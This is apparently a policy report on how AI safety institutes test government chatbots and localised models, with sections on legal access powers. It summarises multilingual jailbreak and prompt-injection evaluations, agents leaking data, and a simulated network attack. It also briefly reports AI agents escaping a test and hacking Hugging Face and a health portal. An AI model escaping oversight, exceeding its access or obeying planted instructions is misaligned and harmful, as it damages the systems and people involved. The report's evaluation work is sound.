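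New instructions don't change the model's parameters, so results about its underlying abilities should still hold. Results about refusals might not hold, because the local instructions could conflict with the vendor's own or give an attacker something new to exploit.

OpenAI's promises are also specific enough for an outsider to check. Testers could ask the general and Estonian versions the same few hundred history questions and have Estonian speakers check whether the facts in the answers differ. They could also ask the model about material that local law restricts and see whether the notice appears. OpenAI's account of its approach does not mention an outside body running either test.

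Earlier test results carry over least after **further training**, because it changes the model's parameters. A model trained further on a million pages of local text is, strictly speaking, a new model. The original model's scores are a reasonable first guess at how the new one would perform, particularly if the training was light. But training can add abilities, and it can weaken refusals, even unintentionally. An institute would have to repeat its tests of both dangerous abilities and safeguards.

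Data and tools create risks that the general model did not have. For example, a chatbot can leak tax records only if it has access to them. GDS reduced this risk by removing pages likely to contain personal data and by rejecting questions that contain a phone number, email address or card number. Reducing it is harder when an assistant needs personal data to do its job.

The Singapore and Korean institutes have jointly tested for this kind of failure. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as preparing a new employee's first day or handling a refund. They tested whether the agents, without being attacked, would look up more information than they needed or send information to the wrong person. Each institute built its own test environment with mock email, databases and calendars, and a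 second AI model played the user.

None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the job but mishandled data on the way, which a test of the final result alone would miss. An agent can also appear safe only because it failed at the task, since an agent that never sends an email cannot leak data in it. Baek and colleagues therefore left a safety criterion out of the score if the agent never reached the risky step, and separately counted how often this happened.

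The workplaces were invented, so the results do not show how any ministry's assistant behaves. But a ministry could easily run the same kind of test by replacing the mock database with a copy of its own system, filled with records of fictional people.

**Local hosting** changes who monitors the model's use. GDS runs Claude through Amazon's cloud service, inside the government's own account, and only people with access to that account can see the data. This is good for privacy, but Anthropic presumably cannot read the conversations to look for misuse, so GDS has to detect attacks itself. Test results that depended on the vendor's filters, account bans or monitoring no longer hold, though results about the model's abilities and trained refusals do if the host runs exactly the same model.

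| Change | Results from the general model that should still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Local instructions | Underlying abilities, such as hacking or knowledge of weapons | Refusals; accuracy on local law; notices about omitted content |
| Further training | None for certain; old scores are a first guess | Abilities, refusals and accuracy |
| Data and tools | Underlying abilities | Leaks; wrong actions; hidden instructions in documents; accuracy of answers |
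| Local hosting and monitoring | Abilities and trained refusals, if the model is identical | Filters; detection of misuse; how fast staff respond |

### What the joint exercises found outside English

The international network has run joint tests that are directly relevant to language. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and mostly showed that the institutes needed to make their methods match, according to Korea AISI's summary. Two larger exercises followed in 2025.

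*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise on safeguards. The Singapore institute led it and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language, though some languages got only part of it. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A third AI model judged the responses, and people from the participating institutes then reviewed them. Where the two disagreed, the human judgement counted.

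One model gave an acceptable response 85.1% of the time, averaged over the languages, and the other 73.7%. The report does not show which model had which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but for both models the result in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English one.

Jailbreaking was the weakest category overall, and the problem was bigger than the averages suggest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the other languages, scoring about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other. An institute therefore cannot work out how safe a model is in Korean by subtracting a few points from its English score.

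The reviewers also found that in several languages the models opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway, which a quick check could miss. The AI judge often passed these responses because of the warning. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would seem impolite, so a judge looking for the word "no" could misjudge those responses too.

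People who test a national version need to know the country's law as well as its language. One prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team reviewing the Cantonese responses pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model had no copyright reason to refuse the request there.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the exercise on agents in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The UK institute led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In Singapore's part, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which now included Hindi but no longer Cantonese or Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and some were harmless but easy to do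 carelessly.

The larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged about 23%. A fail did not always mean harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures.

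Only the larger model did better in English than in most other languages, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. Translation errors in the tools probably added some noise. The AI judges were also less reliable than in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

Both exercises ran each test only once in most languages, and the first used models that were already old by 2026, so their figures are weak evidence of how Claude or ChatGPT performs today. The exercises do support testing in each language a service will use, with native speakers checking at least a sample of the results.

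### An illustration: how many requests are enough?

Suppose an institute sends a national chatbot 300 dangerous requests in the local language, and the chatbot refuses them all. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such test.

If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers calculate a 95% upper bound on *p* by finding the failure rate that would produce a clean run 5% of the time. For 300 requests, they solve (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/*n* when there are no failures in *n* requests.

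So a model with a perfect score on 300 requests could still fail on 1% of such requests. That rate might be tolerable for rude language, but it is harder to accept for instructions on making a weapon.

To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the institute needs about 3,000 requests without a failure. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the institute would then need about 4,750 requests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%. It would have to repeat the test for each language the claim covers.

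The requests must also be independent and resemble the ones the institute is worried about. If the testers write 30 requests and reword each of them ten times, the sample is closer to 30 independent requests than to 300. The 251 jailbreaking prompts in the multilingual exercise had this weakness because they used only 16 types of attack. Even if a model had passed all 251, the bound would have been no better than 1.2%.

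A lenient judge weakens the result further. If an AI judge misses one in five real failures, a run of 300 with no detected failures can only support an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate. For a language in which AI and human judges often disagree, people may have to read most of the 3,000 responses, and a small institute probably wouldn't have enough staff for that.

During GOV.UK Chat's two public pilots, users made 508 attempts to jailbreak it, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that the filters stopped them all. The rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the success rate, but the attempts don't meet its conditions. One person may have made many of them, most users were probably not skilled attackers, and GDS changed the chatbot between the pilots. The count would also miss any attack that GDS failed to recognise. The 508 attempts are decent evidence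 that casual misuse rarely works. The institute's expert attacks would be better evidence of how the chatbot would hold up against a determined criminal, if their number and success rate were public.

### Open-weight models need no permission

An institute needs staff and hardware to test an open-weight model, but the developer cannot refuse the test, record the questions or replace the model halfway through. The institute can also retrain the model, inspect its internals and keep the same copy to repeat the test a year later.

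The American institute, CAISI, has shown that an institute can test models even from developers in a rival country. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

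BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests in a jailbreaking test, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered.

Part of that gap may come from the test set-up. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, so CAISI must have used a hosted service, which may have had filters that the DeepSeek weights lacked. A ministry that added its own filters to DeepSeek could get a better result than 94% suggests. The US government also had a commercial interest. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, used the findings to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A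 host country choosing between American and Chinese models has good reason to rerun the tests itself, which it can do when the weights are open.

NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model that CAISI tested, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An institute that tested the model only in English would miss the censorship in Chinese. If Singapore used the model in a public service, people who asked in Mandarin could get a different account of a political event from people who asked in English.

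Institutes can test an open-weight model before its weights are published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3 at a time when its developer, Moonshot AI, had released it as a service but had not yet published the weights. The model completed the UK institute's simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later released the weights, so any institute with enough hardware can now check that result.

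Smaller institutes can do this work too, at least with smaller models. As part of the agent exercise, the French institute tested a model it hosted itself. The Korean institute compared six open-weight models and found that larger ones generally passed more of the safety tasks, with one exception it could not explain.

### National models built on open weights

An institute can test Nvidia's Nemotron models in the same way. If a local company trains one on the country's language and records, the new weights belong to that company, so the institute doesn't need Nvidia's permission to test them. If the company publishes the weights, the institute can test them freely. Otherwise it needs the company's agreement, which the government could make a condition of funding, as South Korea could with its home-grown models.

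The institute could also run the same 3,000 requests on Nvidia's original model and on the national model, and compare the results to see how the local training had changed the safeguards. This is nearly impossible to find out about a closed model. With a customised ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to provide both versions and confirm that nothing else had changed.

The institute still can't test the whole service just by downloading the weights. It also needs its own government's help to test everything the ministry has added around the model.

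Japan has begun such testing with a domestically built model. On 27 October 2026, the company Preferred Networks released PLaMo 3.1 Prime, with help on safety evaluation from NICT, the national communications research institute and a partner of the Japanese safety institute. The source is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). The older version refused questions about improper conduct, while the new one explains what is wrong with the question's premise. However, NICT was not an independent tester, because the model came out of its joint research with Preferred Networks.

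NICT is also building a platform that could test foreign models in Japanese. The platform automatically generates risky questions and evaluates the answers, so a developer cannot raise a model's score by training it on a fixed list of questions. In one trial, the platform prompted a publicly available model to write an email in the name of an invented authority, and the model produced text that could have been used for investment fraud. NICT and its partners argue that foreign models are spreading through Japan without enough checks from a Japanese point of view. One partner, the cloud company Sakura Internet, wants to start using the platform in the fiscal year starting April 2027 and is considering it for the Japanese and foreign models it hosts. The partners have not said which models they will test, how often, or how much of the results they will publish.

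## Should access depend on goodwill or on law?

No British law requires a company to give the UK institute a closed model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the Labour government should now deliver it. By early December 2026, the government's only step towards this was one clause in a cyber security bill. The clause could let officials test some models that British organisations already use, but would probably not help the institute see a model before release.

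### The case for a legal power

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the main parliamentary argument for legislation in its November 2026 report. As long as cooperation is voluntary, it argued, a company can decide whether the institute sees a model, whether to disclose an incident and what to do about a bad test result.

A right to access the model would not oblige the company to report an incident or fix a fault. The committee therefore lists other gaps besides the lack of access powers: no independent party has to verify a company's safety claims, the company need not produce evidence of safety before release, and the government cannot restrict or halt a deployment. The committee also wants stronger controls on how companies train models and use them internally, which might have helped with the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian health portal.

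The MPs want the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. They concede that this would be very difficult because most of the companies developing the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". The committee is therefore also taking evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

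The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, had gone further in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identifies harm. It complained that the UK institute has excellent testers but no connection to anyone who can act on their findings. In June, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5 after the institute's testers had broken its safeguards for single questions within hours, and Anthropic alone decided whether that was acceptable. A regulator might well have agreed with Anthropic, but it would have had to make a decision and be accountable for it.

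Ministers resisted this kind of law until the autumn of 2026. A government witness told a committee that the state should build its own expertise first, and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In May 2026, a minister was asked about changing the cyber security bill in response to AI. The minister praised the institute for having "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they released models, and said the government would keep the bill under review, according to Westminster Brief.

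That position became harder to defend after the summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported the same day that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October, the minister told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The minister also said the government was considering how the bill could deal better with AI cyber-attacks and loss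 of control.

### The October clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it also covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government tabled its amendment on AI on 19 October.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, opposes the clause and explains how it could reach a developer anywhere in the world. If a British energy company used an American model, the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. The government would then have broad discretion to inspect the developer, test its platform and require it to test the model, and could sanction it if it refused. The same could apply to the developer of an open-weight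 model if the energy company's software was built on that model's weights.

The government describes a more modest purpose. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment should help the government learn how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a broad power can have a modest purpose. But if ministers still have to write the detailed rules, the bill would probably not oblige any developer to hand over a model as soon as it passes.

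The definitions could also narrow the clause considerably. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that mandatory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the rules define an incident (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

On Smith's account, the government's power over a developer depends on the developer having a customer that runs an essential service in Britain. The clause would therefore not have entitled the institute to access Mythos 5.1 in September, when Anthropic was supplying it only to American organisations. It might cover a restricted model that a British power company was already using under trusted access.

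The clause may also leave out the chatbots that ministries run. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised another amendment that would commit the government only to reviewing whether its own services should come under the bill. Until the bill covers those services, officials might be able to test Claude because an energy company uses it, but have no power under the bill to examine GOV.UK Chat.

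Telecompaper also reports a plan to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the restriction applies to test results, the UK could share them with the Australian and Canadian institutes but not with those in Japan, South Korea or Singapore.

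Smith objects that the government introduced such a wide power at the last substantive stage, with perhaps one day for debate. That is a fair complaint about procedure, especially as the power would leave so much for ministers to settle later. The Commons did have some chance to examine the subject. In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced an inquiry that would assess the bill's new protections. The committee had just questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the institute.

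MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when Prime Minister Burnham said the government would pass it. In the same statement, he warned of a dangerous tipping point, but he "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

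### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Opponents of compulsion point to Britain's dependence on foreign models. A developer that dislikes a British requirement can release its model late in the UK or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

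Companies evidently hold products back from some markets, but these figures are weak evidence about a testing law. Britain had no such law, so something else must have caused its 7%. The EU's higher rate may partly reflect its AI law, but the EU also has strict rules on data protection and competition. Even if a testing law raised Britain's rate to the EU's, four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. That could still be harmful if one of them was the model the National Cyber Security Centre most needed.

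The US government is a bigger obstacle than the companies. If Britain had had an access law in June, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, the company could not have obeyed both governments and would almost certainly have obeyed its own. A fair law would excuse a company in that position, so the US government could suspend Britain's right of access by using export controls. A parliamentary committee argued in July that researchers face a related danger because foreign powers could remove access to key technologies (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026).

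A law could, however, make an informal request from Washington easier to refuse. In September 2026 the companies had no British legal duty to cite in response to the White House's request. If British law had required developers to let the institute test a model before selling it in the UK, Anthropic could have replied that it could not withhold Opus 5.5 from the institute and also launch it in Britain. The White House would then have had to drop the request, accept a delayed British launch or issue a formal order that it might have to defend in court. A legal requirement would therefore carry a real risk of the delays that opponents of compulsion fear.

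Another objection is that a company that trusts an institute will give it deeper access than the legal minimum. The AI Security Institute says that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it "non-public tooling and safeguard details" for its 2025 work on their protections. Parliament could require a company to supply a version of a model without safeguards, but it could hardly make the company's engineers want to help find faults. A company forced to cooperate might pass every request to its lawyers and hand over only what the law required.

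Still, voluntary access also had limits. The institute had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. A law could guarantee a minimum number of days and access to a helpful-only version of the model, while leaving the parties free to agree on more. The objection therefore applies mainly to a badly designed law that replaces cooperation. It's less clear whether companies would keep offering more than the minimum once the law set one.

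### How goodwill has worked so far

Goodwill has overcome companies' reluctance before. The institute's access improved in the months after MPs raised the problem in May 2024, without any new law. In April 2026 it received Mythos Preview, while the EU still did not have the model despite its much stronger legislation. However, the EU's power to evaluate models had not yet taken effect.

The arrangement failed in September, when the institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 or, reportedly, Opus 5.5. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld a model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By Narayan's account, British officials spent weeks talking to the companies and the US government before they regained, in October, the access that the companies had previously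 given voluntarily. The talks took place at events ranging from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute's model of pre-release access has been under threat. The threat came mainly from Washington, where a British law would have limited force. A law would be more useful after the institute gets a model. It could guarantee enough time for testing, require the company to respond to findings and let the institute publish them. Goodwill has led to many repairs to safeguards, but it has not given the institute a right to any of these.

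### One government as host, customer and tester

The British government seeks investment from AI companies, buys their products and employs the people who test those products. The Cabinet Office has housed both the institute and the drive to adopt AI in government since July 2026. Onwurah's letter addresses Narayan, who speaks for the institute, as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

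The letter also raises a personal conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Anthropic had appointed Clifford to a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. ARIA does not run the institute, and there is no evidence that Clifford influenced its tests, but the case shows how closely the government and one of its suppliers are connected.

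The dates give some grounds for suspecting that this has affected the institute's work. The government signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 13 February 2025. The next day it renamed the institute and stressed security over bias. Between December 2024 and November 2025, a period that includes both that memorandum and the one with OpenAI, the institute's blog listed no new report on a named unreleased model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office responded that the institute still worked closely with the company.

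All of this has innocent explanations. The institute spent much of 2025 attacking the two companies' safeguards, and a department trying to regain access has good reason to be polite. There is also strong evidence that the institute's testers are not under orders to protect the government's suppliers. The head of its red team announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 on the day Anthropic launched it. The institute published a detailed account of Mythos 5's attack on a real developer, including its own mistakes. It also released unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, while it was still trying to regain access to American models.

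Commercial pressure could more easily affect which products the institute examines. Its critical reports are about general models, which the government can discuss without embarrassing a department that has just bought one. The institute did test GOV.UK Chat, a public service, but outsiders have only a short, favourable summary of the result. This is not evidence of interference, but outsiders would not know if a department suppressed an awkward finding about its own chatbot.

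The institute's reliance on goodwill creates a second conflict, because a critical report could annoy a company whose next model the institute wants to test. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the institute published its incident report. Pressure from Washington is the more likely explanation, but other institutes may have noticed the timing. A legal right to access would reduce this worry because a company could not lawfully withhold its next model in response to criticism.

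One proposal, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, would separate testing from enforcement by giving a new regulator the power to compel and intervene. The UK institute could then concentrate on testing, though companies might speak less openly to testers who could pass their findings to the regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

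Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan would have certified British firms, rather than the government, test a ministry's chatbot. But a firm that depends on ministries or vendors for its next contract has its own reason to be lenient, so someone independent would need to check its work.

Neither proposal settles who pays when a tested system still causes harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks. In a public service the deployer is the government, so a ministry could be liable for a fault in a foreign model that it had no right to inspect.

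### Legal powers in the EU, South Korea and Japan

The EU has the clearest power to test a company's model. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of its AI Act has allowed the EU AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

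Even this power is weak on pre-release testing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. By early December 2026 the AI Office did not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, but the power had been in force for only four months, so this is weak evidence of how useful it will be. Companies may also answer requests for documents more fully because they know the office could test the model.

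South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can demand documents and inspect premises if it suspects a breach. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The law also gives South Korea's AI safety institute a legal basis, but no express right to obtain a company's model.

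The maximum fine under the Korean law is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), which is too small to matter to OpenAI or Anthropic. The law's threshold may also be a problem because it relies on computing power, which is an imperfect guide to risk.

Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies should cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but the law has no penalties. The changes outlined in November 2026 would require companies to guard against cyber-attacks, but would not in themselves entitle the Japanese institute to test a model.

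| Law | In force? | What officials can demand | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: October 2026 clause | No | Inspection and testing of critical suppliers, according to Smith | Sanctions; details to follow |
| EU: AI Act | Yes; evaluation power since August 2026 | Access to the model, including source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes, since January 2026 | Risk assessments, documents and inspection of premises | 30 million won |
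| Japan: AI law of 2025 | Yes | Cooperation, with no means of enforcing it | None |

None of these laws clearly gives a safety institute access to a model before release. Britain's informal arrangement has produced more early access than any of them, so a British law modelled on another country's would not guarantee the level of access that the institute now gets at best.

### Testing as a condition of purchase

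A government can also get testing rights by refusing to buy without them. Unlike a memorandum, a purchase contract is binding, and it can cover the exact system that the public will use. It also does not require Parliament to pass anything. For the chatbot on a benefits website, a ministry could require the vendor to:

- give the institute the configured chatbot, including its instructions, tools and filters, at least four weeks before launch
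- supply a version without safeguards for tests of dangerous abilities
- give notice before changing the underlying model, and keep the old version running until the institute has repeated its tests
- fix serious faults before payment, and let the institute publish a summary of its findings.

No sovereign partnership is publicly known to make purchases conditional on access for the country's safety institute. Britain's memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain no such condition, and none appears in the published accounts of the deals in Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. Governments often keep contracts confidential, so some may include one. The closest known case in practice is GOV.UK Chat, which Britain's institute helped to test by attacking it before launch, but the government has not said that any contract required the test.

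The Australian parliamentary committee's proposal uses similar leverage, with land and electricity instead of a purchase, and South Korea could use its funding of domestic models in the same way. A ministry buying a finished American product has less power over the vendor and loses most of it once staff depend on the service, so the testing terms need to be in the first contract.

Buying a product gives a government a stronger claim to test that product than to test the vendor's next model. Singapore is a customer of Anthropic and an investor in it, but gets no priority access to unreleased models. A contract cannot override American export law, but it could require the vendor to help a ministry move to a tested alternative if the US government cut off access to the model.

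The British government will soon have a chance to try this approach. Narayan's October statement describes two pilot programmes in which frontier AI helped to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 collections of government code in 18 departments. The government is now urgently extending the work to more of its systems. There is a strong case for independently testing an AI system that can read and change government code, particularly after the incident in July. Narayan did not name the models or say that the institute must test them first.
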